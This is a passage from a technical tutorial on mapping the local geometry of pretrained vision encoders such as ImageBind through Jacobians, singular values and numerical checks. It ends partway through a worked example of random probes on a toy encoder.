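# Mapping the local geometry of a pretrained encoder's embedding space with gradient descent and Jacobian estimates

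## Encoders, embeddings and the Jacobian

A pretrained encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as an image, into a fixed-length list of numbers, its embedding. The network is trained once, usually on a very large dataset, and its weights then stay fixed. Other programs use the embedding instead of the input. An encoder's local geometry is how its embedding changes when the input moves slightly from a starting point. A small change to the input can move the embedding a long way or hardly at all. The two main tools for studying this are the Jacobian, a matrix of partial derivatives, and gradient descent, which changes an input in many small steps, each chosen to reduce some error.

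An encoder is a function f that takes m numbers and returns n numbers, with n usually far smaller than m. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) mostly uses ImageBind, a public model that places images, text and other kinds of data in one embedding space. An ImageBind image has 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so m is 150,528, and n is 1,024. Google's more recent EmbeddingGemma 2 maps text, images, audio and video to vectors of 768 numbers, rescaled to length 1 (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, *EmbeddingGemma 2*, 2026).

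One encoder often serves many applications. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a single image encoder and used it, without changing its weights, for tasks including object detection and image segmentation. Any component on top of an encoder f computes g(f(x)) for some function g. If two inputs x and x′ have the same embedding, then g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)) for every g, so training a component on top of a frozen encoder cannot separate them.

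The argument applies only to components whose sole input is the embedding. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, commonly use the encoder's patch tokens (one vector for each small square of the image), as in the experiments of *LeVLJEPA* (2026). Two images with the same overall embedding can still have different patch tokens, so such a model may well distinguish them. An analyst should check which vector the downstream component uses before calling it "the embedding".

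### Reading a class from an embedding

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder trained on images paired with text. To classify a picture, a user writes a short text for every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and embeds the texts and the picture. Each class's score is the cosine similarity between its text embedding and the picture's embedding, which is their dot product after each is scaled to length 1. A softmax then turns the scores, multiplied by a constant, into probabilities. This is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training examples.

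*Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (Salman, Shams and colleagues, 2024) points out that with only two classes, the decision depends only on the sign of f(x)·(t0 − t1), where t0 and t1 are the two text embeddings. This is because the softmax never changes which score is larger.

The other common readout is a trained linear head. Training fits a weight vector w and an offset b to the embeddings z of labelled examples, and the score is w·z + b. *FOCUS* (2026) benchmarks retinal-image models using logistic regression of this form on frozen embeddings. With either readout, the decision changes when the class margin, the score of the current class minus the score of another, passes zero. The boundary between two classes is flat in embedding space, so any curvature it has in input space comes from the encoder.

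### What an analyst wants to know about one input

Suppose someone has one image x and one encoder. The usual questions are these:

- Which small changes to x move the embedding most, and by how much?
- Which changes leave the embedding where it is?
- How far from x do those answers stay true?
- What change to x would produce a particular embedding, say that of a different picture?
- How close is the nearest input that the classifier puts in another class?
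- Would the same change have the same effect on a different encoder?

Test-set accuracy doesn't answer these questions, and neither do statistics about how the embeddings of a whole dataset spread out. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) tests 26 pretrained vision encoders on finding the picture with the same shapes in the same positions as a query picture, when the two share no colours. Three measures of how evenly the embeddings spread had negligible correlations with accuracy, between 0.02 and 0.11. A measure taken from the Jacobian, roughly the number of independent directions in which the embedding responds, had a correlation of 0.69. That leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and the 26 encoders come from only seven families of training method, so they are not 26 independent observations. The result is a decent reason to look at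 local behaviour, but it doesn't prove that local behaviour causes success at the task.

### The Jacobian and its singular values

The Jacobian J of an encoder at x is a table with n rows and m columns. The entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of the i-th embedding number with respect to the j-th input number. For ImageBind that makes about 154 million entries, and all of them can change when x changes. The point of the table is the first-order approximation: for a small change d,

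f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + Jd.

If f is smooth, the error shrinks roughly with the square of the length of d, so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter. The formula does not specify how small the step must be for the approximation to be accurate. Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026), in *Beyond Local Linearity*, found that the size of a trained image encoder's response matches the prediction only up to a limited distance, which an analyst has to measure.

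Salman and colleagues expect the approximation to work well because, they say, vision transformers (a now common type of image encoder that cuts a picture into patches) are nearly piecewise linear. They attribute this to ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. But the standard vision transformer uses GELU, a smooth function (*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, 2026), so it is not exactly linear in any region. The definitions below still hold, since they require only a derivative at x, and GELU is differentiable everywhere.

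A matrix with 154 million entries is not something anyone can read. The singular value decomposition rewrites it as a sum of simple pieces:

J = s1·u1·v1^T + s2·u2·v2^T + … + sn·un·vn^T.

Each v is a unit vector in input space, each u is a unit vector in embedding space, and each s is a gain, zero or positive. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. A small step of length a along v1 moves the embedding by a·s1 along u1, and the same holds for each later v, s and u. By convention s1 is the largest of these gains, and no unit vector in input space has a larger one.

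The null space is the set of changes d with Jd = 0, which leave the embedding fixed to first order. The normal space is the set of changes perpendicular to the null space, and the v's with non-zero gains span it. Any change d splits in exactly one way into a part in the null space and a part in the normal space, and only the normal part contributes to Jd.

When n is smaller than m, a null space must exist. J has n rows, so at most n of its gains can be non-zero, and the normal space has at most n dimensions. The null space therefore has at least m − n of the input space's m dimensions. For ImageBind, that is at least 149,504 of 150,528 dimensions, or more than 99%. If an encoder scales its embedding to length 1, as EmbeddingGemma 2 does, changing the input can change the embedding's direction but not its length. J then has no component along the embedding, so at most n − 1 gains are non-zero,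 which is 767 of 768 for EmbeddingGemma 2.

A large null space follows from having far fewer outputs than inputs, so it is not evidence for or against an encoder. Even a perfect image encoder with 1,024 outputs would have a null space of the same size. The important question is whether a person would also consider the changes in that space irrelevant. The size of the null space also depends on what the analyst takes as the output. One common vision transformer, ViT-B/14, turns a 224 by 224 image into 257 vectors of 768 numbers, or 197,376 numbers in total, which is more than the input contains. Someone who analyses all of those vectors together cannot assume that there is a null space, although some directions may still have very small gains.

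### The pullback metric

Another way to hold much of the same information is the m-by-m matrix J^T J, the pullback metric. It measures the length of an input change by the embedding change it causes:

d^T (J^T J) d = ‖Jd‖².

The metric J^T J measures an input change by how far it moves the embedding, so a change to thousands of pixels can be short and an invisible one can be long. The eigenvectors of J^T J are the input directions v, and its eigenvalues are the squared gains. A change in the null space has length zero, so the metric is called degenerate or singular. J^T J does not record which direction the embedding moves. Questions about classes need that direction, because the margin f(x)·(t0 − t1) changes at the rate (Jd)·(t0 − t1), which has to be computed from J itself.

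The formula uses ordinary straight-line distance between embeddings, and Bond, Özlü and colleagues (2026) state in *Task-Induced Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* that this is a modelling decision. A different distance, given by a positive-definite matrix H, leads to J^T H J instead. The null space is the same for every such H, because a vector Jd has length zero under H only when it is zero, but the gains and the other directions can change. Bond and colleagues tested one model, which estimates camera position with nine output numbers, and found that a distance suited to rotations left their ranking of the important image patches almost unchanged (a rank correlation of 0.995). This is a mild test because the model has only nine outputs, so an analyst who reports gains should name the distance used.

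### A toy encoder

A three-number input is enough to see all of this at work. Take

f(x1, x2, x3) = (3·x1, 0.5·x2 + x3²),

so m = 3 and n = 2. Its Jacobian is

```
J = | 3    0      0    |
    | 0   0.5   2·x3   |
```

At the origin the entry 2·x3 is zero, and the decomposition can be read straight off the matrix.

| Quantity at the origin | Value |
|---|---|
| Gains | 3 and 0.5 |
| Input directions with those gains | the x1 axis and the x2 axis |
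| Null space | the x3 axis (m − n = 1 dimension) |
| Normal space | the plane of x1 and x2 |
| Pullback metric J^T J | diagonal, with entries 9, 0.25 and 0 |

For the step d = (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), the linear prediction for the new embedding is (0.3, 0.1), but the true value is (0.3, 0.19). The whole error, 0.09, comes from the square term in x3. The Jacobian predicts no effect in the x3 direction, but "null" means only that there is no first-order effect.

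The inputs with exactly the same embedding as the origin satisfy x1 = 0 and x2 = −2·x3². They form a parabola that is tangent to the null direction, the x3 axis, at the origin, so moving in a straight line along that direction leaves the set. The gains also change with position. The smaller gain at the origin, 0.5, grows to about 2.06 at x3 = 1.

The Jacobian at a single point can give the wrong distance to a classifier's decision boundary. For example, a linear head on the toy encoder could compute the score 1 − z2, where z2 is the second embedding number, and assign class A when the score is positive. The origin scores 1. According to the Jacobian there, only x2 affects the score, and the boundary lies at x2 = 2. But the input (0, 0, 1) is also on the boundary, at half that distance, even though the Jacobian implies that moving along x3 has no effect on the score.

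### Where the approach comes from

Two groups applied these ideas to transformers in 2024. Salman and colleagues computed the Jacobian of ImageBind, split the input space into null and normal parts, and used gradient descent to make one image's embedding match another's. *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) follows the zero-eigenvalue directions of the pullback metric from point to point. It builds on the theory in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I. Theoretical foundations* (Benfenati and Marta, 2022), which treats a network as a chain of smooth maps and uses the degenerate metric to derive equivalence classes, sets of inputs with the same output. *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III* (2024) extends the framework to non-smooth layers such as ReLU.

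The groups use similar terms for different sets of inputs. Salman and colleagues call two inputs equivalent when their embeddings agree, while Benfenati and colleagues mostly compare a model's final predictions. Inputs with equal embeddings get equal predictions from any classifier that takes only the embedding as input, but inputs with equal predictions can have different embeddings, so equivalence classes based on predictions are generally larger.

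Both techniques predate vision transformers. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) altered images imperceptibly so that a network's internal representations of them resembled those of quite different images. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) used J^T J to predict which changes to a photograph people would notice most and least, then tested the predictions on human observers. Early layers of an object-recognition network predicted human sensitivity better than deep ones, so a large gain in a deep encoder is poor evidence that a person would see the change.

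### Why the input has to be continuous

A derivative describes the effect of arbitrarily small changes, so the input has to allow them, as images and sound do. A stored picture has only 256 levels per colour value, but the encoder also accepts values between those levels. The restriction applies again only when someone saves the altered picture, and rounding can then erase a change smaller than one level.

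Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. A text model first splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), and there is no token one-thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog". The model then looks up each token in a table of vectors, with 512 numbers per token in EmbeddingGemma 2, and all later computation is continuous. The Jacobian of a text model is therefore taken with respect to those token vectors. But the table contains finitely many vectors, and almost every point near one of them corresponds to no text. Benfenati and colleagues faced this problem with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They moved the token vectors, kept them within the range of the original ones, and used the word-filling part of BERT to turn the results back into words. Steps in vector space and changes in the sentence do not correspond one to one under this procedure.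 Salman and colleagues suggest studying models with discrete inputs indirectly, through an embedding space shared with images.

Some published "Jacobians" of language models differ from the ordinary Jacobian, J. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, takes derivatives with respect to token vectors, but holds the attention weights, normalisation factors and parts of the activation functions fixed at their values for one sentence. Multiplying the resulting "detached" matrix by the token vectors reproduces the model's output for that sentence with a relative error of about one in a million. Golden notes that the matrix does not predict the output for neighbouring inputs. J approximates how the output changes near a given input, so the very low rank that Golden found in the detached matrices cannot be used as an estimate of the rank of J.

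## Computing the Jacobian and checking that it is right

Automatic differentiation, which software libraries use to train neural networks, can also compute an encoder's Jacobian in a few lines of code. The code returns a matrix of the right shape even if it has differentiated the wrong function or if rounding has destroyed the smaller gains. So most of the work is defining f precisely beforehand and testing J afterwards. ImageBind's image encoder, with 150,528 inputs and 1,024 outputs, is a good example to work through.

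### Deciding what f is

In training mode, many networks can give different outputs for the same input. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero, some networks skip whole blocks at random, and batch normalisation uses statistics from the other images in the batch. Evaluation mode switches all of this off. The code of glass_box_umap, a package for explaining low-dimensional maps of data, copies the model and puts the copy in evaluation mode before differentiating it, which is good practice. Forgetting to switch modes does little harm in ImageBind's image branch, which skips no blocks even in training, but it would make the Jacobian badly wrong in the motion-sensor branch, which skips blocks at a rate of up to 0.7.

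The analyst also has to choose where in the preprocessing f starts. ImageBind resizes a photograph, crops the central 224 by 224 pixels and scales the colour values to between 0 and 1. It then normalises each colour by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.27. Resizing and cropping belong outside f, since otherwise m would be the size of the original photograph. Normalisation can go inside or outside. If f starts from the 0-to-1 pixels rather than the normalised ones, the chain rule multiplies each column of J by 3.6 to 3.8, and every gain grows by a factor in that range. The singular vectors also shift a little, because the factor differs slightly between colours. Readers therefore need to know where f starts to interpret a gain or a step length.

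ImageBind treats a still image as a two-frame video by repeating the picture to fill both frames. This repetition has to happen inside f. If an analyst differentiates with respect to the repeated version instead, the Jacobian has 301,056 columns and includes directions in which the two frames differ, which no change to a still image can produce.

At the output end, ImageBind takes the class token (one extra vector that the network processes alongside the 256 patch vectors), multiplies it by a matrix to get 1,024 numbers, and scales the result to length 1. Call the vector h before scaling and z = h/‖h‖ after it. The two Jacobians are related by

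J_z = (I − z·z^T)·J_h / ‖h‖.

The bracket removes any movement along z, so at most 1,023 gains are non-zero, and dividing by ‖h‖ rescales them. J_z is the Jacobian to study for a classifier that uses cosine similarity, since its output depends only on z, while J_h is the one to study for a linear head trained on unscaled embeddings. ImageBind also multiplies its depth-image embeddings by 5 and its thermal ones by 10 after scaling them to length 1, which increases the gains of those branches by the same factors.

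Some encoders turn off gradient tracking inside their embedding function f to save memory. According to its documentation, PyTorch's *torch.func.jacrev* still computes gradients if tracking is turned off around the call, but not for operations where it is turned off inside f. It treats the results of those operations as constants, so their contribution is missing from the Jacobian J, and no error message appears.

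### Rows or columns

A differentiation library can compute products with J without storing J itself. Forward mode takes an input direction v and returns Jv, the resulting change in the embedding. Reverse mode takes an embedding direction u and returns J^T u, which gives the rate at which the embedding's component along u changes with each input number. If v has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, forward mode returns one column of J, and reverse mode returns one row when u has that form. According to the documentation of JAX, another such library, either product takes about three times the arithmetic of evaluating f once.

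ImageBind's J has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, so computing all of it takes 1,024 passes in reverse mode or 150,528 in forward mode. The image encoder has 630 million parameters and processes 257 vectors per image, so one pass takes very roughly 2 × 630 million × 257, or 3 × 10^11, operations. On a GPU that sustains 10^13 operations per second, the full matrix would take about half a minute in reverse mode and 80 minutes in forward mode. PyTorch's *Jacobians, Hessians, hvp, vhp, and more* times both modes on a one-layer function. With 2,048 inputs and 32 outputs, reverse mode took 0.47 milliseconds and forward mode took 6.97. With 32 inputs and 2,048 outputs, forward mode was faster, at 0.72 milliseconds compared with 8.44.

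Both libraries can compute Jacobian products for many directions at once. In a JAX example, 128 reverse-mode products took 70.5 milliseconds one after another and 3.5 milliseconds as a batch. The speed-up will probably be smaller for a large encoder, because the example's function was tiny and a large encoder can use much of a GPU's capacity on a single image.

Memory is the usual obstacle. Reverse mode has to keep the intermediate values of every layer, and a batch of directions multiplies the working space. SOLVAX's *Memory-bounded Jacobians* points out that a full batch can exceed the device's memory even when the finished Jacobian fits. For example, each layer of ImageBind's image encoder has 16 attention heads with 257 by 257 weights, and the gradients of one layer's weights for all 1,024 rows take up 4.3 GB, while the finished J takes only 617 MB in 32-bit numbers. In PyTorch, the `chunk_size`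 setting limits memory use by controlling how many rows to compute at a time. A value of 1 gives a plain loop, which also avoids the restrictions that batching places on the code inside f.

In outline, for an image `x` already cropped and normalised:

```
f = lambda x: encoder(x.unsqueeze(0)).squeeze(0)
J = jacrev(f, chunk_size=16)(x).reshape(1024, -1)
```

Salman and colleagues ran their ImageBind experiments on a workstation with two NVIDIA A5000 GPUs, so an ordinary laboratory can compute an exact Jacobian for a model of this size. Someone who needs only the overall sensitivity can estimate it from a few random probes without computing the full Jacobian.

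### From the matrix to the gains

A thin singular value decomposition gives the gains directly and returns only the 1,024 input directions that can have non-zero gains. The full decomposition would also return a basis for the null space, and storing all its input directions would take about 90 GB.

Working with JJ^T takes less memory, because this 1,024 by 1,024 matrix occupies only 4 MB. Its eigenvalues are the squared gains s^2, and its eigenvectors are the embedding directions u. The input directions are v = J^T u / s.

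Computing the gains from JJ^T makes the small ones inaccurate, because JJ^T has the square of J's condition number, which is the largest gain divided by the smallest. If the gains run from 10 down to 0.001, the eigenvalues of JJ^T run from 100 down to 0.000001. Arithmetic in 32 bits keeps about seven digits, so rounding errors in JJ^T are around 100 × 10^-7, or 0.00001, which is ten times the smallest eigenvalue. The computed value of that eigenvalue could be anything of about that size, and if it is negative, its square root is not a real number and can't be used as the gain. In general, using JJ^T loses gains below about 1/3,000 of the largest. Decomposing J itself, also in 32 bits, can recover gains down to around a millionth of the largest.

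The analyst can avoid this loss by converting J to 64-bit numbers before multiplying. JJ^T then preserves gains down to about 10^-8 of the largest, which is finer than the errors already present in a 32-bit J. Converting all of J at once doubles its storage to 1.2 GB. To use less memory, the analyst can convert and multiply a block of columns at a time and add up the results.

Neither route gives dependable singular vectors when two gains are nearly equal. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) lists close singular values among the inputs for which a decomposition may return wrong results, and recommends 64-bit arithmetic as a partial remedy. The problem is also partly mathematical, because when two gains are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane they share is a valid answer. Two correct runs can therefore return different vectors, so comparing the planes makes more sense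 than comparing individual vectors.

### Rounding error in J itself

Automatic differentiation applies the exact rules of calculus to each operation, so it has no step size and none of the approximation error that comes with one, but it still rounds at every operation. The rounding error depends on machine precision, the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the format can hold. NVIDIA's *Accuracy Considerations* lists 23 fraction bits for the ordinary 32-bit format, 10 for FP16 and 7 for BF16 (the two common 16-bit formats). The gaps are therefore about 0.0000001, 0.001 and 0.008. A Jacobian from a 16-bit model has two or three correct digits at best, and its small gains may be just noise.

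Converting a 16-bit model to 32 bits before differentiating helps a lot. The conversion doesn't restore digits that the weights lost in rounding, so it defines a slightly different encoder, but the Jacobian of that encoder will be accurate.

Calculations on 32-bit numbers can still run at lower precision. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, PyTorch by default runs convolutions in TF32, a mode that uses only the first 10 fraction bits of each number. ImageBind cuts the image into patches with a convolution, as vision transformers commonly do, so its first layer can be accurate to three digits while the rest of the network is accurate to seven. Setting `torch.backends.cudnn.conv.fp32_precision = "ieee"` turns off TF32 for convolutions.

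Two runs of the same backward pass can also disagree. Floating-point addition depends slightly on the order of the terms, and fast GPU routines do not always add in the same order. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), all four routines that PyTorch can use for attention have a deterministic forward pass, but the three fast ones have a non-deterministic backward pass by default. The embeddings can therefore be identical in every run while the rows of J change. Calling `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` forces repeatable versions or disables the routine that has none. These differences are normally about as large as other rounding errors, so they matter mainly for the smallest gains and when comparing two Jacobians digit by digit.

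In PyTorch, an image processed in a batch may not give exactly the same result as it does alone. So when an analyst subtracts two nearly equal embeddings, both should come from batches of the same size.

### Choosing a finite-difference step

A finite difference estimates a derivative from values of f alone, so it makes a useful independent test of J. The central difference along a unit direction v is

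Jv ≈ (f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)) / 2h.

Two errors pull the choice of h in opposite directions. The formula ignores the curvature of f beyond second order, which costs about h²·M/6, where M is the size of the third derivative along v. Rounding costs about ε·F/h, where ε is machine precision and F is the size of f, because the subtraction cancels most of the digits and the division by h magnifies what is left. The sum is smallest when

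h³ = 3·ε·F/M.

If f is well scaled, meaning that F and M are both around 1, the best step is close to the cube root of ε. The smallest error is then around ε^(2/3).

| Format | Machine precision | Best step, roughly | Best error, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2 × 10^-16 | 0.000006 | 4 × 10^-11 |
| 32-bit | 1 × 10^-7 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |
| TF32 and FP16 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| BF16 | 0.008 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

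The University of Illinois course demonstration *Testing Derivatives and Automatic Differentiation* shows both errors in 64-bit arithmetic. As h falls from 0.1 to 0.0001, each tenfold reduction cuts the central-difference error a hundredfold, from 5.8 × 10^-3 to 5.8 × 10^-9 in one of the two outputs. The next reduction, to h = 0.00001, should give an error of 5.8 × 10^-11 but gives 4.7 × 10^-11, because rounding has become noticeable. This step is close to the one in the table.

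Users often run into rounding error first. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, a correct linear layer fails PyTorch's derivative test because the user ran it in 32 bits with the default step, 0.000001, which suits 64-bit numbers. A linear function has no curvature, so rounding caused the entire discrepancy. Another thread, *Gradients are different on single and double precision*, concerns a loss F that sums about 10,000 terms. A step of 0.001 would be reasonable if F were about 1, but F is about 10,000, so the step changes it by only one part in ten million. That is the precision of a 32-bit number, and the estimated gradient can be off by 100%.

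A unit-length change spread evenly over an image's 150,528 numbers alters each by only 0.0026, and a step of 0.005 alters each by 0.000013. In true 32-bit arithmetic, that is still about a hundred times the gap between neighbouring numbers near 1. In TF32 the gap is 0.001, so rounding would leave most pixels unchanged as they enter the first layer. The encoder may also stay close to linear over steps much longer than 0.005, in which case a longer step gives a better estimate. It is safest to try steps over several powers of ten and use the range in which the estimate hardly changes.

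### The dot-product check

For any vectors u and v, u·(Jv) equals (J^T u)·v, because both are u^T J v. Forward mode computes Jv and reverse mode computes J^T u, through largely separate code. The analyst draws about ten pairs of random unit vectors and compares the two values for each pair.

A reasonable pass mark is a difference below 10^-5·‖Jv‖ in 32 bits, or 10^-12·‖Jv‖ in 64 bits, which allows for some rounding error to accumulate over many layers. Dividing the difference by the dot product instead of ‖Jv‖ could make a correct J appear to fail. A random u in 1,024 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to Jv, so the dot product is typically only 1/32 of ‖Jv‖ and sometimes almost zero.

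The size of a discrepancy often indicates its cause. A discrepancy near one part in a thousand suggests TF32 or FP16. If it changes from run to run, dropout is probably still on. A fixed ratio between the two numbers, such as 3.7, means that one product went through the pixel normalisation and the other didn't. The check is worth repeating with the stored matrix J in place of one of the products, because this reveals whether J's columns are in a different order from the pixels of v. That mistake is easy to make when one program stores colours first and another stores them last.

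Some operations have no forward-mode rule. PyTorch's suggested workaround is to apply reverse mode twice, and the same technique can produce Jv. But Jv then comes from the backward code that the check is supposed to test, so the check will pass even if a backward rule is wrong.

A larger problem is that the check only shows that both modes use the same matrix, which may belong to the wrong function. Golden's detached matrices, which are computed with a language model's attention weights held fixed, would pass if both modes held those weights fixed.

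### The Taylor check

To find out whether J belongs to f, the analyst has to compare it with values of f. The Taylor remainder is the part of the change in the embedding that J fails to predict:

R(h) = ‖f(x + hv) − f(x) − h·Jv‖.

If J is right and f is smooth, halving the step h divides R by about 4. If J is wrong along v, R also contains a term proportional to h, so halving a small step divides R by only about 2.

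The toy encoder from earlier, f(x1, x2, x3) = (3·x1, 0.5·x2 + x3²), shows both cases at the origin. The full step is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), and the wrong Jacobian has 0.4 where the right one has 0.5.

| Fraction of the step | R with the right J | Divided by | R with the wrong J | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0900 | | 0.1100 | |
| 1/2 | 0.0225 | 4.0 | 0.0325 | 3.4 |
| 1/4 | 0.0056 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 3.1 |
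| 1/8 | 0.0014 | 4.0 | 0.0039 | 2.7 |
| 1/16 | 0.0004 | 4.0 | 0.0016 | 2.4 |

At the longer steps, the curvature of f masks the error in J, so someone who stopped after one halving might accept a ratio of 3.4. The check needs at least four halvings in a row with ratios between about 3.7 and 4.3, along several random directions. A higher ratio at some steps is fine, because it means only that f has little second-order curvature along that v. The remainder can even be zero, as it is along x1 in the toy example.

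32-bit arithmetic may not be precise enough for four halvings. ImageBind's embedding has length 1, so rounding keeps R from falling much below 10^-7, and after 32 layers that floor could easily be ten times higher. Once R reaches the floor, it stops shrinking and jumps around. This looks like a failed check, but it comes from rounding and isn't evidence for or against J. 64-bit arithmetic lowers the floor by a factor of several hundred million. Many GPUs are slow at 64-bit arithmetic, but the check needs only a few dozen evaluations of f, and the encoder's weights take up about 5 GB in that format.

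If the remainder R doesn't shrink as h decreases, even while h is still large, f usually contains something random. If f rounds its input to 256 colour levels, small steps don't change the embedding. With ReLU units, R can shrink at the wrong rate when steps are long enough to cross a kink and at the expected rate when they are shorter.

PyTorch has a built-in test that combines this comparison with the dot product. According to PyTorch's *Gradcheck mechanics* (2026), the default version rebuilds the whole Jacobian by central differences, one input number at a time. For ImageBind, this would take 301,056 evaluations. The fast version draws random vectors u and v, estimates Jv from two evaluations of f, and compares u·(Jv) with the value from a single backward pass. It is a convenient first check when run in 64-bit precision, but it uses only one step size, so it cannot show how the error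 shrinks as the step size does.

When an encoder's output has unit length, one more test takes very little compute. Because the length is fixed, the embedding's derivative has no component along the embedding itself, so a backward pass with u = f(x) should return zeros up to rounding. If it doesn't, the analyst has probably differentiated the unscaled embedding.

That property also rules out the check used in glass_box_umap, which compares f(x) with J·x. The check works for networks whose output scales in proportion to their input, but there is no reason to expect the two to agree for a transformer with offsets (constants added inside the layers). With unit-length output they can never agree, because J·x is always perpendicular to f(x).

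### The singular-vector check

Random directions say little about any single gain. A random v has an overlap of only about 1/388 with a given input direction in ImageBind, so an error confined to that direction barely affects the Taylor remainder. It makes sense, then, to measure along the singular vectors themselves. For each v with gain s, the analyst computes

‖f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)‖ / 2h

and compares it with s. All 1,024 comparisons take 2,048 evaluations of f.

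Salman and colleagues made this comparison for ImageBind on one photograph. For each right singular vector, they estimated the local directional Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the embedding changes along that direction within a set distance. The estimates, plotted below the singular values, follow them closely, which is good evidence that the large gains are real. The researchers don't report the error for individual gains, how they computed J, or what precision they used, so a reader can't tell how far down the list of singular values the agreement holds.

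A stricter version of the test requires agreement within 1% for every gain that the measurement can resolve. In 32 bits with h = 0.005, rounding adds an error of about 0.00002 to each measured rate for an embedding of length 1, so gains below about 0.002 cannot be checked that precisely. A longer step or 64-bit arithmetic lowers that limit. The measured change should also point along u, and its dot product with u, divided by 2h, should equal s.

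When the two curves disagree, the shape of the gap usually identifies the cause:

| Pattern across the gains | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Measured rates level off while the computed gains keep falling | Rounding in the finite difference |
| Computed gains level off near 1/3,000 of the largest while the measured rates keep falling | JJ^T in 32 bits |
| The same ratio at every gain | A different input or output scale in J and in f |
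| Agreement at small gains, measured rates too low at the largest | A step too long for the steepest directions |
| Scatter at all gains, different on every run | Dropout, or 16-bit arithmetic |

The difference must be central. In the toy encoder, x3 has zero gain at the origin, but a one-sided step of length h along it changes the embedding by h², which gives an apparent rate of h. The central difference gives zero because the changes on the two sides cancel.

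This check can pass with a badly wrong Jacobian. Suppose a bug sets every column of J for the red channel to zero. The faulty matrix's right singular vectors with non-zero gains then have no red component, so moving along them leaves the red values unchanged, and the measured rates match the faulty gains exactly. The Taylor check along random directions would catch the bug, since about a third of each random direction's components are in the red channel.

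## Estimating sensitivity without the full matrix

Computing one ImageBind Jacobian takes about half a minute, so there is little reason to avoid it for a single image. But if the output is all 257 vectors of ViT-B/14, J has 30 billion entries and fills 119 GB, and computing full ImageBind Jacobians for 10,000 images would take more than three days. An analyst who can only query an encoder through an API that returns embeddings can't differentiate it. In these cases, the analyst can often still estimate the quantities they wanted from J, such as the largest gain or the sum of the squared gains.

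### The largest gains

Power iteration estimates the largest gain, s1, and its input direction. It starts from a random unit vector v, computes Jv in forward mode and then J^T(Jv) in reverse mode, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's gain, so the direction with the largest gain soon dominates. The estimate of s1 is ‖Jv‖. For the toy encoder at the origin, where the gains are 3 and 0.5, starting from (1, 1, 1)/√3 gives an initial estimate of 1.756, which rises to 2.999 after one round and 2.999999 after two.

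The iteration converges quickly on the toy example because the largest gain is six times the next. In general, the unwanted part of v shrinks by a factor of (s2/s1)² per round. If s2 is 95% of s1, a tenfold improvement takes about 22 rounds, or 44 products with J or J^T. The estimated gain converges faster than the direction because its error depends on the square of the unwanted part. The estimate of s1 can therefore level off while v is still a mixture of two directions, so an analyst who needs the direction should check that v has stopped changing. Apart from rounding, the estimate never exceeds s1, because no unit vector has a larger gain.

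The Lanczos method computes the same products but keeps the vectors from every round and finds the largest gains of J within the space they span. It also estimates s2, s3 and so on. By the standard error bound, it needs about 4 rounds for a tenfold improvement in the same 95% case. Rounding errors gradually make the stored vectors less perpendicular, and the method then returns extra copies of gains it has already found. Making each new vector perpendicular to all earlier ones prevents this. For 50 rounds on ImageBind, the stored input vectors take up only 30 MB.

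### A leading subspace in one batch

In power iteration and Lanczos, each product depends on the previous one. The randomised singular value decomposition computes its products in batches, which suits a GPU better. To find the k largest gains and their directions, the analyst draws k + p random input vectors, where p is a safety margin of about 10, and multiplies each by J. The resulting embedding changes lie mostly along the u's with large gains, so an orthonormal basis Q for them captures most of what J does. Another k + p products, in reverse mode, give the small matrix Q^T J, and its singular value decomposition approximates the leading part of J's. For ImageBind with k = 64 and p = 10, that is 148 products instead of 1,024.

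The error depends on the gains left out. Even the best rank-k approximation of J has an error of √(s_{k+1}² + … + s_n²), measured as the square root of the sum of squared errors over all entries. The expected error of the random version is at most √(1 + k/(p − 1)) times that, which is 2.8 times for these values. This is fine if the gains fall steeply after the 64th, but not if they level off. Multiplying the batch by J^T and J once more before forming Q takes another 148 products and helps considerably, because it weights each direction by the cube of its gain instead of the gain itself.

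### What one random probe estimates

Some questions need only a total or an average, and random probes are enough for those. A probe is a vector c of independent standard normal numbers, one for each embedding number. One reverse pass gives g = J^T c. Multiplying by c^T gives the m-by-n matrix g·c^T = J^T·c·c^T, and since J stays fixed while c varies, its average is

E[g·c^T] = J^T·E[c·c^T] = J^T.

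The last step holds because E[c·c^T] is the identity matrix. Entry (i, j) of c·c^T is c_i·c_j, which averages 1 when i = j, because each number has mean 0 and variance 1, and 0 otherwise, because the numbers are independent with mean 0.

Here are two probes of the toy encoder at the origin:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g·c^T for c = (0.8, −1.2) | 1.92, −2.88 | −0.48, 0.72 | 0, 0 |
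| g·c^T for c = (1.2, 0.6) | 4.32, 2.16 | 0.36, 0.18 | 0, 0 |
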